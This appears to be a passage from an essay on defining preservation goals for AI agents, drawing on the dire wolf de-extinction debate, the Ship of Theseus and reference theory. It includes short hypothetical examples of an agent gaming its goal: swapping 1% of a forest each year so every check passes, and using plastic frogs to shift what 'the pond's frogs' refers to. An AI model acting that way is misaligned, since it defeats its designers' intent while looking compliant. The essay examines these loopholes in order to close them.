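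Colossal says these animals really are dire wolves. It cites their size, wide skulls, heavy build and pale coats, and points out that biologists have no single definition of a species. In a remark that Trembath quotes, its chief scientist, Beth Shapiro, gave the underlying principle that an animal belongs to a species if it looks like that species, acts like it and fills its role.

It is doubtful that the animals meet even this standard. In a separate document on conservation guidelines, Colossal calls them "proxy dire wolves", accepts that gray wolves now fill the dire wolf's ecological role, and says it has no plans to release the animals. It also concedes that no project can perfectly recreate an extinct species. Shapiro later said "They’re grey wolves with 20 edits" and maintained that the company had said so from the beginning. Live Science's *'Our animals are gray wolves'* notes that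 the company explained the editing but presented the animals as dire wolves in its announcement.

How closely the copy matches the original depends on how the original is described. The first three pups match the dire wolf completely on the 20 variants that Colossal selected. Colossal also says that gray wolves and dire wolves share 99.5% of their DNA. A wolf's genome has about 2.4 billion letters, so the other 0.5% is roughly 12 million differences, and the researchers made 20 edits.

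Specialists rejected the claim for two reasons. The IUCN SSC Canid Specialist Group's *Conservation perspectives on gene editing in wild canids* (2025) states that the animals are neither dire wolves nor adequate proxies for them. Its reasons mostly concern traits: there was no evidence that the pups differed in form from gray wolves and resembled dire wolves, and nobody knows enough about dire wolves' behavior and ecology to make a comparison. Better evidence or a better copy could in principle answer that objection.

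Davinack and Daniels (2026), in *Reconstructing traits, not restoring lineages*, argue that a species is a lineage of populations and that extinction ends it, so no copy could restore it. The dire wolf's lineage split from that of living wolves about 5.7 million years ago, and the pups engineered to resemble dire wolves descend from gray wolves. Davinack and Daniels call the error of treating a reconstructed genome as a recovered lineage "lineage–genome conflation". They allow that someone who defines species by ecological role might accept an engineered population as a functional replacement, but they distinguish this from recovering the lineage.

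One might object that this makes de-extinction impossible by definition, a concern that *Philosophy and ethics of de-extinction* discusses. Another reply is that breeding from ancient genes is only a long-delayed form of reproduction, so the offspring do inherit the old lineage. This is more persuasive for a clone grown from a preserved cell than for the pups, which received their variants through a computer file. Davinack and Daniels agree that preserved cells and frozen embryos are hard cases, because they are living material that the lineage produced. The Week's *If it looks like a dire wolf is it a dire wolf* (2025) describes the consensus that relations such as ancestry determine an animal's species, and then questions it.

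A designer has to decide whether a replacement would count, but doesn't have to settle what a species is. Statements by US Interior Secretary Doug Burgum, whose department administers much of the Endangered Species Act, show why this decision matters. Two days after Colossal's announcement, he told employees that people in anguish about losing a species now had an opportunity to bring it back, according to Scientific American's *The Dire Wolf Hoopla Hides the Real Story*, which quotes the Washington Post. He added, "Pick your favorite species and call up Colossal." Public Domain's *Trump's Interior Secretary Has Close Ties To The De-Extinction Company He Promotes* quotes a social media post in which he wrote that de-extinction could help create "a future where populations are never at risk". Salon (2025) reports that his department had sent the White House a proposal to weaken the Act's protection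 against harm on the day of the announcement, though the timing alone doesn't show a connection.

Doyle (2025), in *Company claims to resurrect extinct dire wolves. Skeptics doubt it*, reports that Burgum was also enthusiastic about using the technology to help species that are still alive. The IUCN group agrees that gene editing might do this, for instance by adding genetic diversity to small, inbred populations. The remark about calling up Colossal raises a separate problem. If a lookalike counts as the species, then letting the species die costs no more than making the lookalike, and an agent with a trait-based preservation term would act on that calculation. High Country News asks whether releasing a tankful of desert pupfish lookalikes would meet the species' recovery goals, and finds that the Act offers little guidance.

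On December 1, 2026, Colossal announced two more pups, made from the cells of a second, unrelated gray wolf. IBTimes UK's *Dire Wolf Revival Sparks Debate* reports that this brings the total to five, and that biologists still disagree about what the animals are.

### When is it still the same forest?

Forests and bodies replace their parts all the time, so "the same forest" can't mean the same wood. In the ancient puzzle of the Ship of Theseus, a ship's owners replace each plank as it rots until none of the originals remain, yet it seems to be the same ship throughout. Thomas Hobbes added a collector who saves the old planks and reassembles them. Both ships then have a historical claim to be the original, one through continuous repair and use and the other through its material.

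An agent needs a rule for such cases, and a lax one is easy to exploit. Suppose a forest counts as the same from one year to the next if at least 99% of its trees remain. An agent could replace 1% of the original trees each year with plantation pines and pass every annual check, and after a century no original tree would be left. Requiring each new tree to grow from the forest's own seed would stop this. The same requirement would make no sense for a ship, so the rule has to depend on the kind of thing it protects:

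| Protected thing | Change it survives | Change that ends it |
|---|---|---|
| One frog | New cells replace old ones | Another frog takes its place |
| A pond's frog population | Offspring replace their parents | Frogs from a dealer replace them |
| An old forest | Seedlings replace fallen trees | Planted pines replace them |
| The text of a book | New copies replace old ones | The last copy burns |

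The second row may be too strict for some purposes. Conservationists often restock a site from another population of the same species. A designer who wanted to allow this would have to identify the whole species as the protected thing, instead of one pond.

If designers ask people for a rule about when a thing still exists, people may answer in terms of what the thing does, which is the kind of description that history was supposed to replace. In *Folk Teleology Drives Persistence Judgments*, Rose, Schaffer and Tobia review an experiment about a rock that supplied minerals to microorganisms. People's judgments of whether the rock still existed depended strongly on whether it still supplied the minerals, with no detectable difference between a dented rock and one ground to powder. In the researchers' own study of 203 people, the average rating for whether an institute was still the same one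 was 3.79 out of 7 if it had changed its courses and 2.62 if it had given up teaching. If people judge a reef this way, they may accept an artificial one that shelters the same fish. Two of the three researchers think philosophers should disregard such judgments, but a designer trying to protect what people care about can't disregard them as easily.

### What the finger points at

Someone who points at a frog also points at an amphibian, a member of kind A and many molecules. Philosophers call this the qua problem, and *The Qua-Problem and Meaning Scepticism* (Douglas, 2018) discusses it as an obstacle for causal theories of reference. Putnam's own example avoids the problem only because he says "this *liquid*", so the listener already knows what kind of sameness to look for.

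More examples help somewhat. If the designer points at several frogs and some tadpoles, the target is probably not one particular frog or the adult form. But every example is also a collection of molecules, so adding examples can't rule out molecules as the target. The designer has to say "this animal" or "this population", and the agent's model has to contain animals or populations for the phrase to refer to. The goal therefore still includes a description, though a much shorter one than a list of the frogs' properties. The place and time of the pointing should be easier to carry over, since an agent with a molecular model can still locate whatever was in the pond at noon on a given day.

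Pointing more than once also creates a risk that the goal will come to refer to something else. Devitt (1998), in *Historical–causal theories*, describes a name as connected to its bearer through many encounters after the first naming, which helps explain how a name can come to refer to something new. This flexibility is useful for words, but an agent could exploit it in a goal by putting plastic frogs in front of people until "the pond's frogs" came to mean the plastic ones. The designer could prevent this by counting only the pointing done before the agent began to act.

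### History without structure

The frogs that an agent blended and sealed in a cold jar have an impeccable history, since every molecule in the jar came from the pond's own frogs. The timber from a felled forest likewise came from that forest. History therefore has to work together with a structure measure. Let H(s) be the part of the present world that continues the thing the designer pointed at. The agent then scores

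m(d(H(s)))

so only things with the right history count, and they count only for the structure they still have. With the number of kinds of living frog as m, the pond scores as follows:

| What the pond's site now holds | Kinds by appearance | Right history | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offspring of all three original kinds | 3 | Yes | 3 |
| Frogs of the same kinds from a dealer | 3 | No | 0 |
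| Plastic frogs in three colors | 3 | No | 0 |
| The original frogs, blended, in a jar | 0 | Yes | 0 |

Frozen embryos of all three kinds would also have the right history, and whether they count as living frogs depends on m. The formula still contains d, so changing the agent's model can still change the score. If the agent came to describe the world in molecules and m were assembly, the jar would have the right history and nearly the full score.
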